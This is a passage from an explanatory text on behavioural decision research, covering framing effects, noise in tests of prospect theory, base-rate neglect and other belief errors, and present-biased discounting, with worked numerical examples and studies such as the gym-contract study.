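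However, the two versions leave out different information. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and some readers take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who reads the descriptions this way has good reason to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. In most earlier studies, the framing effect disappeared when the descriptions were complete.

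DeKay and Dou tested 18 combinations of descriptions in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). They found a framing effect even with complete descriptions, but only 97 people had seen those. DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026). Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. These are the percentages who chose the risky option.

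| Descriptions | Gains | Losses | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with incomplete certain options | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Complete, with both good and bad outcomes | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

More than half of the standard effect disappeared when the descriptions were complete, but a real effect remained. Selective descriptions could also reverse the usual effect. When the certain option was described only by its bad outcome and the risky option only by its good one, 62% took the risk in the gain version. When the descriptions were selective in the opposite direction, only 21% took it in the loss version.

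Prospect theory has no rule for missing information, or for phrases such as "400 people will not be saved". DeKay's best account of the remaining effect assumes that people find this phrase less bad than "no people will be saved". The effect would then come partly from how strong the words are, rather than from a change of reference point.

The usual norm is that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) argues that framing effects reveal something adaptive in human judgment and not just irrationality. Wording often carries useful hints about what a speaker thinks. But when the descriptions are complete, readers of both versions know what will happen to everyone. The 10-point difference therefore means that at least a tenth of the choices depended on the wording, and we can't tell from one version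 alone what those people wanted for the victims.

### How well the patterns hold up

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated the 1979 choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller than in the original. Twelve of 13 contrasts that prospect theory predicts also replicated. This is strong evidence that the majority choices were not a quirk of the original subjects, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of them, since the replication used the same hypothetical questions and another theory might predict the same answers.

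Studies also find loss aversion on average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10, so losses count for about twice as much as equal gains. With this figure in place of 2.25, the person facing a $100 loss on a coin toss would need to win about $234 instead of $274.

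The common ratio effect is less uniform. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, gathered 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. In nearly four fifths of the designs, the safer option was more popular in the original choice than in the scaled-down one. But the effect depended on the design, and was more likely, for example, when the experimenters had scaled down the probabilities a lot.

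### Whether noise could produce the common ratio effect

Even someone who obeys expected utility apart from random errors can appear to show the common ratio effect. Suppose she chooses by the softmax rule with α = 1, and a sure £3,000 gives her 2 more units of expected utility than an 80% chance of £4,000. She takes the sure amount 88% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the difference to half a unit, so she picks a 25% chance of £3,000 over a 20% chance of £4,000 only 62% of the time. Her preference is the same in both choices, but she errs more often when the options are closer in expected utility.

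This simple kind of noise could not take her chance of choosing the 3,000 below 50%, so it doesn't explain why only 35% of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose the 25% chance of 3,000. A mixed population could explain it if the noise varied enough. Suppose 60% of people prefer the 3,000 in both choices and 40% prefer the 4,000. If everyone in the larger group and, by mistake, half of the smaller group take the sure 3,000, 80% take it overall. If the larger group then chooses at random between the scaled-down options, and one in eight of the smaller group picks the 3,000, 35% pick it overall. Everyone's preferences are then consistent with expected utility, but the explanation requires error rates to differ in just the right way between groups and choices.

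McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get round the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. In terms of the same gambles, a person states two amounts:

1. The sure amount m that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000.
2. The amount n for which a 25% chance of n is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000.

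Under expected utility, m and n are equal. Someone with a real Allais preference gives a higher n, because she finds the 4,000 relatively more attractive when neither option is certain. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic tendency for n to be higher than m.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that noise can also distort stated amounts. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount she wins, the prize is $100, and each judgment of expected utility is equally likely to be half a unit too high or too low. Without noise, m and n would both be $64. With noise, m is either $56.25 or $72.25, averaging $64.25. But n is either $36 or $100, averaging $68, because scaling down the probabilities makes the same error count four times as much.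 The averages differ even though the person follows expected utility. If the noise were large enough in the first task, the difference would go the other way.

McGranaghan and colleagues also counted how often one amount was higher than the other. This avoids the problem in this example, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed that it can fail when a person's errors in the two tasks are related. They recommend returning to choices and checking whether the majority switches sides. Under many models of noisy expected utility, an option chosen more than half the time in the original choice should also be chosen more than half the time in the scaled-down one. By this test, 41% of Blavatskyy and colleagues' 143 designs showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, each occurred 10% of the time.

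Part of the gap comes from the choice of gambles. Earlier experimenters mostly used options with similar expected values, where a switch is easiest to produce, while McGranaghan and colleagues tried a wider range. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated that a person who follows prospect theory would switch in only 10.5% of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. People who don't switch across many gambles may therefore still be weighting probabilities.

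The majority test still treats a population as if it had one preference, so the mixed population described above would fail it. But that explanation can account for most of the 41% only if errors keep falling in the way it requires, and nearly six times as often in one direction as in the other. Some of the common ratio effect is probably noise, but probably not all of it. Prospect theory may not be the right explanation for the rest. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found patterns across a wide range of gambles that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility explains.

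### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the effect in 1971. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, yet put a higher price on the second gamble. Prospect theory with a fixed reference point doesn't explain these reversals, since it gives each gamble a single value that should determine both the choice and the price.

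Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences between such gambles and construct them when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noise could explain the behaviour instead. It assumed that each person places a fixed value on each gamble, and that choosing and pricing both add random errors, which may differ in size between the two.

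Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $14 to someone, and she can have $13 for sure instead. Suppose also that her errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $1 when she states a price. She will take the $13 about 40% of the time, but price the gamble below $13 only 16% of the time. She looks more cautious when choosing, even though her preferences are the same in both cases.

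O'Donoghue and colleagues assembled 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from two studies by McGranaghan's group. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the group's, more people chose the safer option than their prices implied. But after allowing for different amounts of noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the group's. These rejection rates are from the strictest version of the test, which assumes that errors and differences between people are symmetric. Under weaker assumptions, the rates were even lower.

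A test that compares only two percentages can easily miss unstable preferences. The studies by McGranaghan's group recorded choices and prices from the same people, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could also check whether each person's price predicted their choices. They sorted the data into 84 groupings, each based on a single pricing task and averaging 815 people. Assuming that preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable average preferences in 77% of the groupings by one statistical method and 82% by another.

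People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groupings and more cautious when pricing in the rest. They tended to be more cautious in choosing when the alternative to a sure amount was a gamble with two outcomes, and more cautious in pricing when the gamble had three. Some of the rejections may have come from assuming normal distributions, since the stated prices were visibly skewed. Still, these results undermine both the old claim that choosing reliably makes people more cautious and the idea that noise alone explains the reversals.

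Pricing errors may not be purely random either. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, argue that people misprice gambles systematically when the gambles are hard to compare with a sum of money. If so, two people with the same preferences could state different prices because one was asked a harder question.

Estimates of how much risk a person will accept also depend on how the observer models noise. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives an example in which an observer fits a standard model to the choices of two people, Anne and Bob. Anne's utility is proportional to money raised to the power 0.2 and Bob's to the power 0.7, so Anne is more risk-averse. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the $10 65% of the time and Bob 62%. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts that Anne will take the sure amount 69% of the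 time and Bob 74%. Tripling the stakes multiplies Bob's differences in utility by 2.16 and Anne's by only 1.25, so his error rate falls much more than hers. Sung and Wincelberg proved that changing the noise can't remove such reversals for this family of utility functions, even if each person has a different noise distribution. For the model to predict that the more risk-averse person always chooses the safer option more often, the observer has to assume a different family of utility functions.

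## False beliefs

In most experiments on gambles, the experimenters state the probabilities. Elsewhere people have to judge probabilities for themselves, and someone who maximises expected utility perfectly will still choose badly if those judgments are wrong.

In the original umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6 and the walker should take the umbrella. If she wrongly thinks the chance is 0.3, she calculates an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 for leaving it, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it. The true expected utility of leaving it is only 4. Her arithmetic is correct and her preferences are ordinary, but the false belief lowers her expected utility by 1.

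She could have reached that belief in several ways. She may be ignorant, because the forecast she read said 0.3 and she had no way of seeing a later one that said 0.6. Similarly, a diner may walk to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. Such ignorance breaks no rule of probability, since the belief fits the person's evidence. Alternatively, the walker may have read the right forecast and reasoned badly from it, perhaps by giving too much weight to the blue sky outside. Or she may want a dry day so much that she talks herself into expecting one, which psychologists call a motivated belief.

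In all three cases she leaves the umbrella at home, but she will respond differently to information. If she is ignorant, she will change her mind when someone shows her the later forecast. If she reasons badly, she may already have all the facts, so repeating them may not help. If her belief is motivated, she may look for a reason to dismiss the forecast.

### Three procedures and their errors

Tversky and Kahneman's three heuristics are the best-known accounts of how people reason badly from evidence they have.

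People who rely on representativeness judge how likely someone is to belong to a class by how closely that person resembles a typical member. They neglect the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the class, as participants did in the Tom W. experiment.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) tested this by giving 171 people five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group read that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other read the reverse. The odds that any given description is of an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the second group, because the starting odds are 70 to 30 instead of 30 to 70. If the first group answers 50%, the second should answer about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

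One description, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession. The median answer in both groups was 50%. Without any description, the groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. People evidently understood the base rate but stopped using it when given a description, even an uninformative one.

People who judge by resemblance also neglect sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys? The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because small samples vary more. But 53 students thought the two hospitals would have about the same number.

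These findings have held up fairly well. A preregistered experiment with 623 people reproduced the results of eight of nine problems from one of Kahneman and Tversky's early articles on representativeness. Researchers have also found base-rate neglect in field settings, hypothetical scenarios and laboratory tasks, according to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. Results are more mixed for the conjunction error that Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated with Linda. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports a replication with 1,032 people in which the error reappeared for Linda but not for a second character, James.

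People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Common things are usually easier to remember, but so are famous, recent and vivid ones, and people overestimate how common those are.

In the best-known experiment, from *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter appears twice as often in first place as in third. In typical text, K appears twice as often in third place. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records that an international project repeated the experiment in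 2016 with about 2,900 people and found the same error, with an average size of half a standard deviation.

The replication confirms the error but not its explanation. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman chose their five from those eight. Someone who had noticed that most consonants are more common at the start of words would get all five wrong without trying to recall any examples.

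Another of their experiments measured recall directly. People heard a list with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Those who tried to recall the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of 99 people who judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. This is better evidence for availability, but two later experiments with 195 Canadian students and similar lists found only a slight effect.

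Anchoring occurs when people consider a number before estimating a quantity and their estimates end up too close to that number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

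Psychologists have reproduced anchoring many times but still disagree about its cause. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust from the starting number, or anchor, towards a better answer and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested this idea and found no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from an anchor.

Errors like these can affect bets as well as estimates. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of success was 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. They may have started from 90% and adjusted too little for the number of draws. If both bets pay the same prize, no attitude to risk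 can explain this choice under expected utility, because anyone who wants the prize should take the better chance of winning it.

### The taxi problem

The same kind of error can look like a preference when the prizes or prices differ. Kahneman and Tversky devised a standard example in the 1970s. A taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In that city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. Participants have to judge how likely it is that the taxi was blue.

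The most common answer is 80%, but the correct answer is about 41%. In 100 accidents like this one, 15 of the taxis would be blue, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue. The other 85 would be green, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those blue. So the witness would say "blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, or about 41% of the time.

Suppose someone offers a bet that costs $6 and pays $10 if the taxi was blue. A woman who believes the chance is 80% expects to receive 0.8 × $10 = $8, for a profit of $2. If her utility is proportional to money, she should accept. At the true probability, the bet pays $4.14 and she loses $1.86 on average.

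Suppose a woman pays $6 for a bet worth $4.14 because she overestimates her chance of winning. An observer who assumes her beliefs are correct would conclude that she enjoys gambling or cares unusually strongly about large prizes. The observer might then expect her to pay $6 for a coin toss that pays $10 on heads. She would refuse, because she knows the chance of heads is a half and she has no taste for gambling.

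The same mistake can be more serious in medicine. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) describe a disease that affects 2% of people, and a test that is positive for 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who don't. Someone with a positive result has only about a 20% chance of being ill. A patient who thought the chance was 96% might accept a risky treatment, and a doctor who knew the true figure might wrongly conclude that the patient was unusually afraid of the disease.

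### How much weight people give to evidence

Bayes's theorem is the rule for combining a base rate with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two possibilities before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. In the taxi problem, the prior odds of blue are 15/85. The witness is four times as likely to say "blue" when the taxi is blue as when it is green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 15/85 × 4 = 0.706, which is a 41% probability that the taxi is blue.

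In 1980, the economist David Grether adapted this formula to measure how people depart from it:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^c

When c and d are both 1, the person follows Bayes's theorem. When d is below 1, she gives the base rate too little weight, and at 0 she ignores it. When c is below 1, she gives the new evidence too little weight. Someone who answers 80% in the taxi problem could have d = 0 and c = 1, because those values give posterior odds of 4 to 1.

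We can roughly estimate d from the experiment with engineers and lawyers. The average answers of 50% and 55% correspond to odds of 1 and 1.22. Changing the base rate therefore multiplied the odds by 1.22 instead of 5.44, which implies that d was about 0.12.

That experiment is an extreme case. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews and meta-analyses many experiments and concludes that people generally underweight both the base rate and the evidence, so both exponents are typically below 1. It reports overwhelming evidence that people infer too little from new information, even from small samples.

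Underweighting of evidence is easiest to see in urn problems. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red balls and one-third white, or the reverse. If someone draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones, replacing each ball after drawing it, the odds are 16 to 1 that the urn is mostly red. A person with c = 0.5 would put them at only 4 to 1, a probability of 80% instead of 94%. People in such experiments usually give odds that are much too low. Base-rate neglect tends to be stronger in stories like the taxi problem, so the exponents probably depend on the task as well as the person.

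An experimenter can't infer both exponents from a single answer. Someone with c = 0.5 and d = 0.5 would answer 46% in the taxi problem, close to the correct 41%, because her two errors nearly cancel. Someone with d = 0.5 and c = 1.63 would answer 80%, the same as someone who ignores the base rate. To separate the exponents, the experimenter has to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence independently. Also, in some experiments one group almost entirely ignores the base rate and another uses it almost correctly, so an average d of about 0.5 would describe neither group.

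### Beliefs that follow wishes

Grether's formula gives the same weight to welcome and unwelcome evidence. People with motivated beliefs may weigh them differently, because they care about what they believe as well as what happens.

Suppose the smoker initially thinks it equally likely that her brand is harmless or harmful. She then reads two reports, one concluding that it is harmless and the other that it is harmful, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of its conclusion. Under Bayes's theorem the reports cancel out. If she gives the good news full weight but raises the likelihood ratio of the bad news to the power of 0.5, the odds that her brand is harmless become 4/2, or 2 to 1. After ten such pairs of reports the odds are 1,024 to 1, so she is almost certain that her brand is harmless even though the evidence was balanced.

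It is unclear how often this happens. Benjamin reports that psychologists have almost unanimously found that people respond more to good news than to bad. But he found the evidence from experimental economics inconclusive, and was unsure whether or when the difference exists. People might also reach the beliefs they want without weighting news selectively. For example, the smoker could avoid reading the reports.

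Motives explain the three heuristics less well. For example, people have no obvious reason to want K to be a common first letter.

Motivated beliefs make preferences particularly hard to infer because a person's utilities influence her probabilities. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes more may also persuade herself that they are safer. Even if an observer knew her beliefs exactly, they would partly reflect what she wanted.

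### Why choices mix beliefs with utilities

Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so a high probability and a modest utility can have the same effect as a low probability and a large one. Suppose two smokers each get 10 units of pleasure from smoking. One believes smoking gives her a 20% chance of serious illness, which she would count as a loss of 40 units. The other believes the chance is 2% but would count the illness as a loss of 400. Each has an expected loss of 8 units, so both smoke. If a tax reduced the net pleasure of smoking to 7 units, both would quit. An observer who sees only these choices can't tell whether a smoker cares little about illness or thinks it unlikely.

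Two smokers who enjoy smoking equally may both be indifferent between smoking and quitting, even though one believes the risk of illness is 20% and the other believes it is 2%. If the true risk is 20%, an observer who assumes both have correct beliefs will infer that illness would be equally bad for each of them. That estimate is right for the first smoker but ten times too low for the second. The mistake could matter a lot for policy, because the second smoker would benefit from a warning that the first doesn't need.

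Giving the two smokers new information can tell them apart. If both learn and accept that the risk is 20%, the first has no reason to change, but the second's expected loss rises from 8 units to 80, and she quits. The test works only if people believe what they hear, so a smoker with motivated beliefs could ignore the warning and look as if she didn't mind being ill.

Another approach is to vary the events on which the prizes depend, as well as the prizes themselves. Suppose a ticket that pays $10 if the taxi was blue has a certainty equivalent of $8 for its owner. She may believe that the chance is 80% and have utility proportional to money. Or she may know that the chance is 41% and have utility equal to her winnings raised to the power of 3.95, which would make her extremely fond of risk. Offering her tickets on other events helps distinguish these explanations, but raising the prize to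 $20 or $100 doesn't, because both imply that the ticket is always worth 80% of the prize to her.

| Ticket pays $10 if | Worth to someone who believes 80% and values money proportionally | Worth to someone who knows the odds and loves risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The taxi was blue | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| A coin lands heads | $5.00 | $8.39 |
| The taxi was green | $2.00 | $8.74 |

Bets on the taxi's colour and the coin thus reveal beliefs and utilities together. But this assumes that the person treats all probabilities alike, which the earlier experiments on gambles give some reason to doubt. People who dislike vague probabilities might pay less for both taxi tickets than their beliefs justify. Someone who treats a 1% chance as if it were 5.5% may know that it is 1%, so a decision weight can look like a false belief.

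The method also assumes that $10 is worth the same whichever event occurs. This is reasonable for a bet on the colour of a taxi, but not for a bet on one's own illness. If the smoker expected to have little use for money while seriously ill, she would pay little for a ticket that paid out only then, even if she thought illness was likely. Savage's theorem, which recovers a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences, relies on the same assumption about prizes in general.

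The most direct way to separate beliefs from utilities is to ask people what they believe. In the smokers' case, accurate answers of 20% and 2% would settle the question. But answers can depend on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for high or low values of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, chosen so that the true value had only a 10% chance of being more extreme. They gave the group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds against the true value being more extreme. The second group should have answered 9 to 1 but gave median odds of only 3 to 1. Events that the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group gave such events an average probability of 34%, but they happened 26% of the time, which made that group look too cautious.

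### What econometricians assume about beliefs

Many economic data sets record what people did but not what they believed. Benjamin suspects this is why economists have paid less attention to false beliefs than to attitudes towards risk and time. To infer utilities from such data, economists usually have to assume something about people's beliefs.

Rawat and Rust explain why some assumption is necessary. In the models they survey, a person's choice in each situation affects her immediate reward and the probabilities of which situation comes next. Her behaviour depends on the rewards, on her beliefs about those probabilities and on how much she discounts the future. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of her behaviour gives only ten independent choice probabilities, but by their count the model has 211 unknowns, 200 of which are beliefs.

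The usual solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from what actually happened and infer rewards from people's choices. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that newer machine-learning methods also make it, even though they don't estimate the probabilities explicitly. These methods use the observed sequence of situations in place of what the person expected, so a false belief could still appear as an unusual reward.

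If the rewards are known, researchers can reverse the procedure and infer the beliefs. Rust and three colleagues did this with professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they estimated how each server thought the direction of aim affected the chance of winning. They concluded that servers made poor choices because these beliefs were distorted.

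Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover an agent's unknown rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant, by watching it in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. But the observer has to know what the agent expects its actions to do in each environment. If a person carries a false belief from the first environment into the second, her choices may still mislead the observer.

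The tennis study avoids that problem by fixing the rewards, but it also assumes that the servers choose well given their beliefs. A server with accurate beliefs who can't work out the best plan might make the same choices as one who calculates perfectly from distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on how to tell these explanations apart.

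## Time inconsistency

A smoker may know exactly how dangerous cigarettes are and still fail to quit when she planned to. Every evening she decides to stop the next day, but she lights up again in the morning. She learns nothing new overnight, so a false belief about cigarettes can't explain the change. If people value outcomes differently as they get closer, she may change her mind because the next cigarette is closer in the morning than it was the evening before.

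### Exponential discounting

Economists usually represent impatience with exponential discounting, in which each day of delay shrinks an outcome's value by the same proportion. An outcome with utility U that is d days away is worth:

δ^d × U

The discount factor, δ, is between 0 and 1, and a lower δ means more impatience.

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 per day and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 99, so this person takes the $100. If both payments move 30 days into the future, they are worth 4.24 and 4.20. The delay multiplies both values by 0.9^30, so their ratio stays the same and she still prefers the $100. Someone with a δ of 0.95 would value tomorrow's $110 at 104.50 and would prefer the $110 however far away both payments were. Neither person would change her choice just because the payment dates got closer.

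### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Under hyperbolic discounting, the same outcome is worth:

U / (1 + kd)

Here k controls how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But she values $100 in 30 days at 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. If she can choose again on the thirtieth day, she will take the $100. Her preference switches when the $100 is nine days away and both payments are worth 10 to her.

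The plan reverses because a day's wait halves the value of a payment due today but takes only 3% off a payment due in 30 days. A k of 1 overstates most people's impatience, but any k above 0.1 produces the same reversal. The two pairs of payments come from Evans and colleagues, who infer discounting from the routes people take to restaurants.

Economists more often use a simpler formula, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed it in 1968, and David Laibson took it up in the 1990s. If u₀ is a person's utility today, u₁ her utility in the next period and so on, she values the whole sequence at:

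u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

δ represents ordinary impatience, as before. β represents present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate outcomes. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When β is below 1, everything that isn't immediate loses the same additional share of its value.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Suppose δ is 1 and β is 0.8. On 1 February, both dates are in the future, so the work feels like 5.6 hours or 6.4, and the person plans to do it on 1 April. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full and the eight hours still feel like 6.4, so she puts the work off. If δ is 1, anyone whose β is below 0.875 would do the same.

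Both formulas describe reversals without explaining them, and hyperbolic patterns also appear in mirror tasks that involve no delay at all.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

People differ in whether they foresee that they will change their minds. Naive agents believe they will stick to their current plans, while sophisticated agents correctly predict what they will choose later.

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film shown that day. The films get better each week, so missing one loses her 3 units of utility on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it. δ is 1, so a person without present bias writes it on the first Saturday, when she loses the least.

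Now suppose β is one half, so she gives future costs half their weight. The table shows how a naive and a sophisticated person with this present bias would compare acting with waiting.

| Saturday | Cost of acting now | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | Expects to act next week at a cost of 5, which feels like 2.5: waits | Knows she will act next week, which feels like 2.5: waits |
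| 2 | 5 | Expects to act next week at a cost of 8, which feels like 4: waits | Knows she would otherwise act in week 4, which feels like 6.5: acts |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to act next week at a cost of 13, which feels like 6.5: waits | Would wait, for the same reason |
| 4 | 13 | Has to act | Would have to act |

The sophisticated person reasons backwards. She sees that on the third Saturday she would put the report off again and miss the best film, so she writes it on the second. Knowing she will do that, she can safely put it off on the first. The naive person makes a sensible-looking plan each week and abandons it the next.

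Foresight can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the same person has a coupon for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Without present bias, she would wait for the last one. If she is naive, she waits for two weeks, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, and then takes the film worth 8 on the third Saturday. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. On the first Saturday she therefore compares 3 now with half of 5, and uses her coupon on the worst film.

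A sophisticated person may act sooner than someone with no present bias. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, but she will miss a sports broadcast worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday gives the best total, 18 − 8 = 10. But with a β of one half, she would put the paper off on Saturday, because writing it then would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her and waiting until Sunday would be worth half of 5, or 2.5. She foresees this and writes it on Friday, for a total of 9 instead of Sunday's 5. An observer who saw her finish early could easily conclude that she had no trouble with self-control.

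### What counts as a bias, and whose preference counts

Impatience alone is not a bias. Expected utility theory doesn't specify how much anyone should care about next year, and a very impatient person who discounts exponentially will still carry out her plans. A preference reversal does violate the norm of consistency, because the person ranks the same two outcomes differently depending on when she chooses, despite learning nothing new. A naive person, who doesn't foresee her own reversals, has a false belief like the ones about taxis and cigarettes, but about herself.

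We can measure the last two separately in the report example. Doing the report means a utility loss of 3 without present bias, 5 with present bias and accurate foresight, and 13 with present bias and naivety. So present bias alone adds 2 to the loss, and the false belief adds another 8.

These totals give every Saturday equal weight, but the person doesn't when she chooses. On the first Saturday, she cares twice as much about that evening's film as about later ones. It isn't obvious that she is wrong to, or that a plan she made a week earlier should take priority over her choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that this is a problem in principle, since a change in behaviour can help a person as she is at one time and harm her as she is at another. They still recommend a "long-run perspective", the view she would have before the first Saturday, with no decision to make yet, because a person's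 preferences at almost every other time can all oppose the one she has at the moment of temptation.

That is a reasonable argument, but a preference isn't mistaken just because it is outnumbered. The smoker makes her resolution in the evening, perhaps just after a cigarette. In the morning she could fairly complain that it was easy to be strict about a craving she didn't yet feel, and in the evening she could reply that her morning choice leaves out decades of later life. Neither discounting formula settles which view is right.

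Writing the report on the fourth Saturday is worse than writing it on the second, whichever view we take. On the first Saturday, writing it on the second feels like a loss of 2.5 and writing it on the fourth like a loss of 6.5. On the second Saturday, the losses feel like 5 and 6.5. After that, she would rather have the report behind her. The naive person, who waits until the fourth Saturday, therefore ends up with an outcome she never preferred. However, her preferences conflict over whether to write the report on the first Saturday or the second. She would choose the first beforehand, but the second once the first arrives. The case for calling naivety a mistake is therefore stronger than the case for calling present bias one.

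### Gym contracts

Exercise takes effort immediately and improves health later, so we would expect people with present bias to exercise less than they plan to. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit.

Gym members on monthly contracts costing over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss was about $600 over a membership.

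Their choice makes more sense given what gym users expected. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but attendance averaged 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a monthly fee of $70 to $85 would come to $7.37 to $8.95 per visit, cheaper than the pass. Members were also slow to leave, cancelling an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they paid extra for the right to cancel at any time.

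A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee to make herself go more often, since each visit then costs nothing extra. That could explain the high price per visit, but not the inflated predictions or the slow cancellations. Naive present bias could explain all three. So could overconfidence about future efficiency, which might lead someone to expect exercise to take less effort soon. Pressure from sales staff might explain the choice of contract and the slow cancellations, and forgetfulness might explain only the slow cancellations, but neither explains why users predicted so many visits. The study is therefore strong evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour, but weaker evidence that present bias is the reason.

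DellaVigna and Malmendier also point out that an observer who saw only the contracts and assumed that members had accurate expectations would conclude that they went at least twice a week. The observer would then overestimate how much exercise members wanted at that price.

### Effort, money and other rewards

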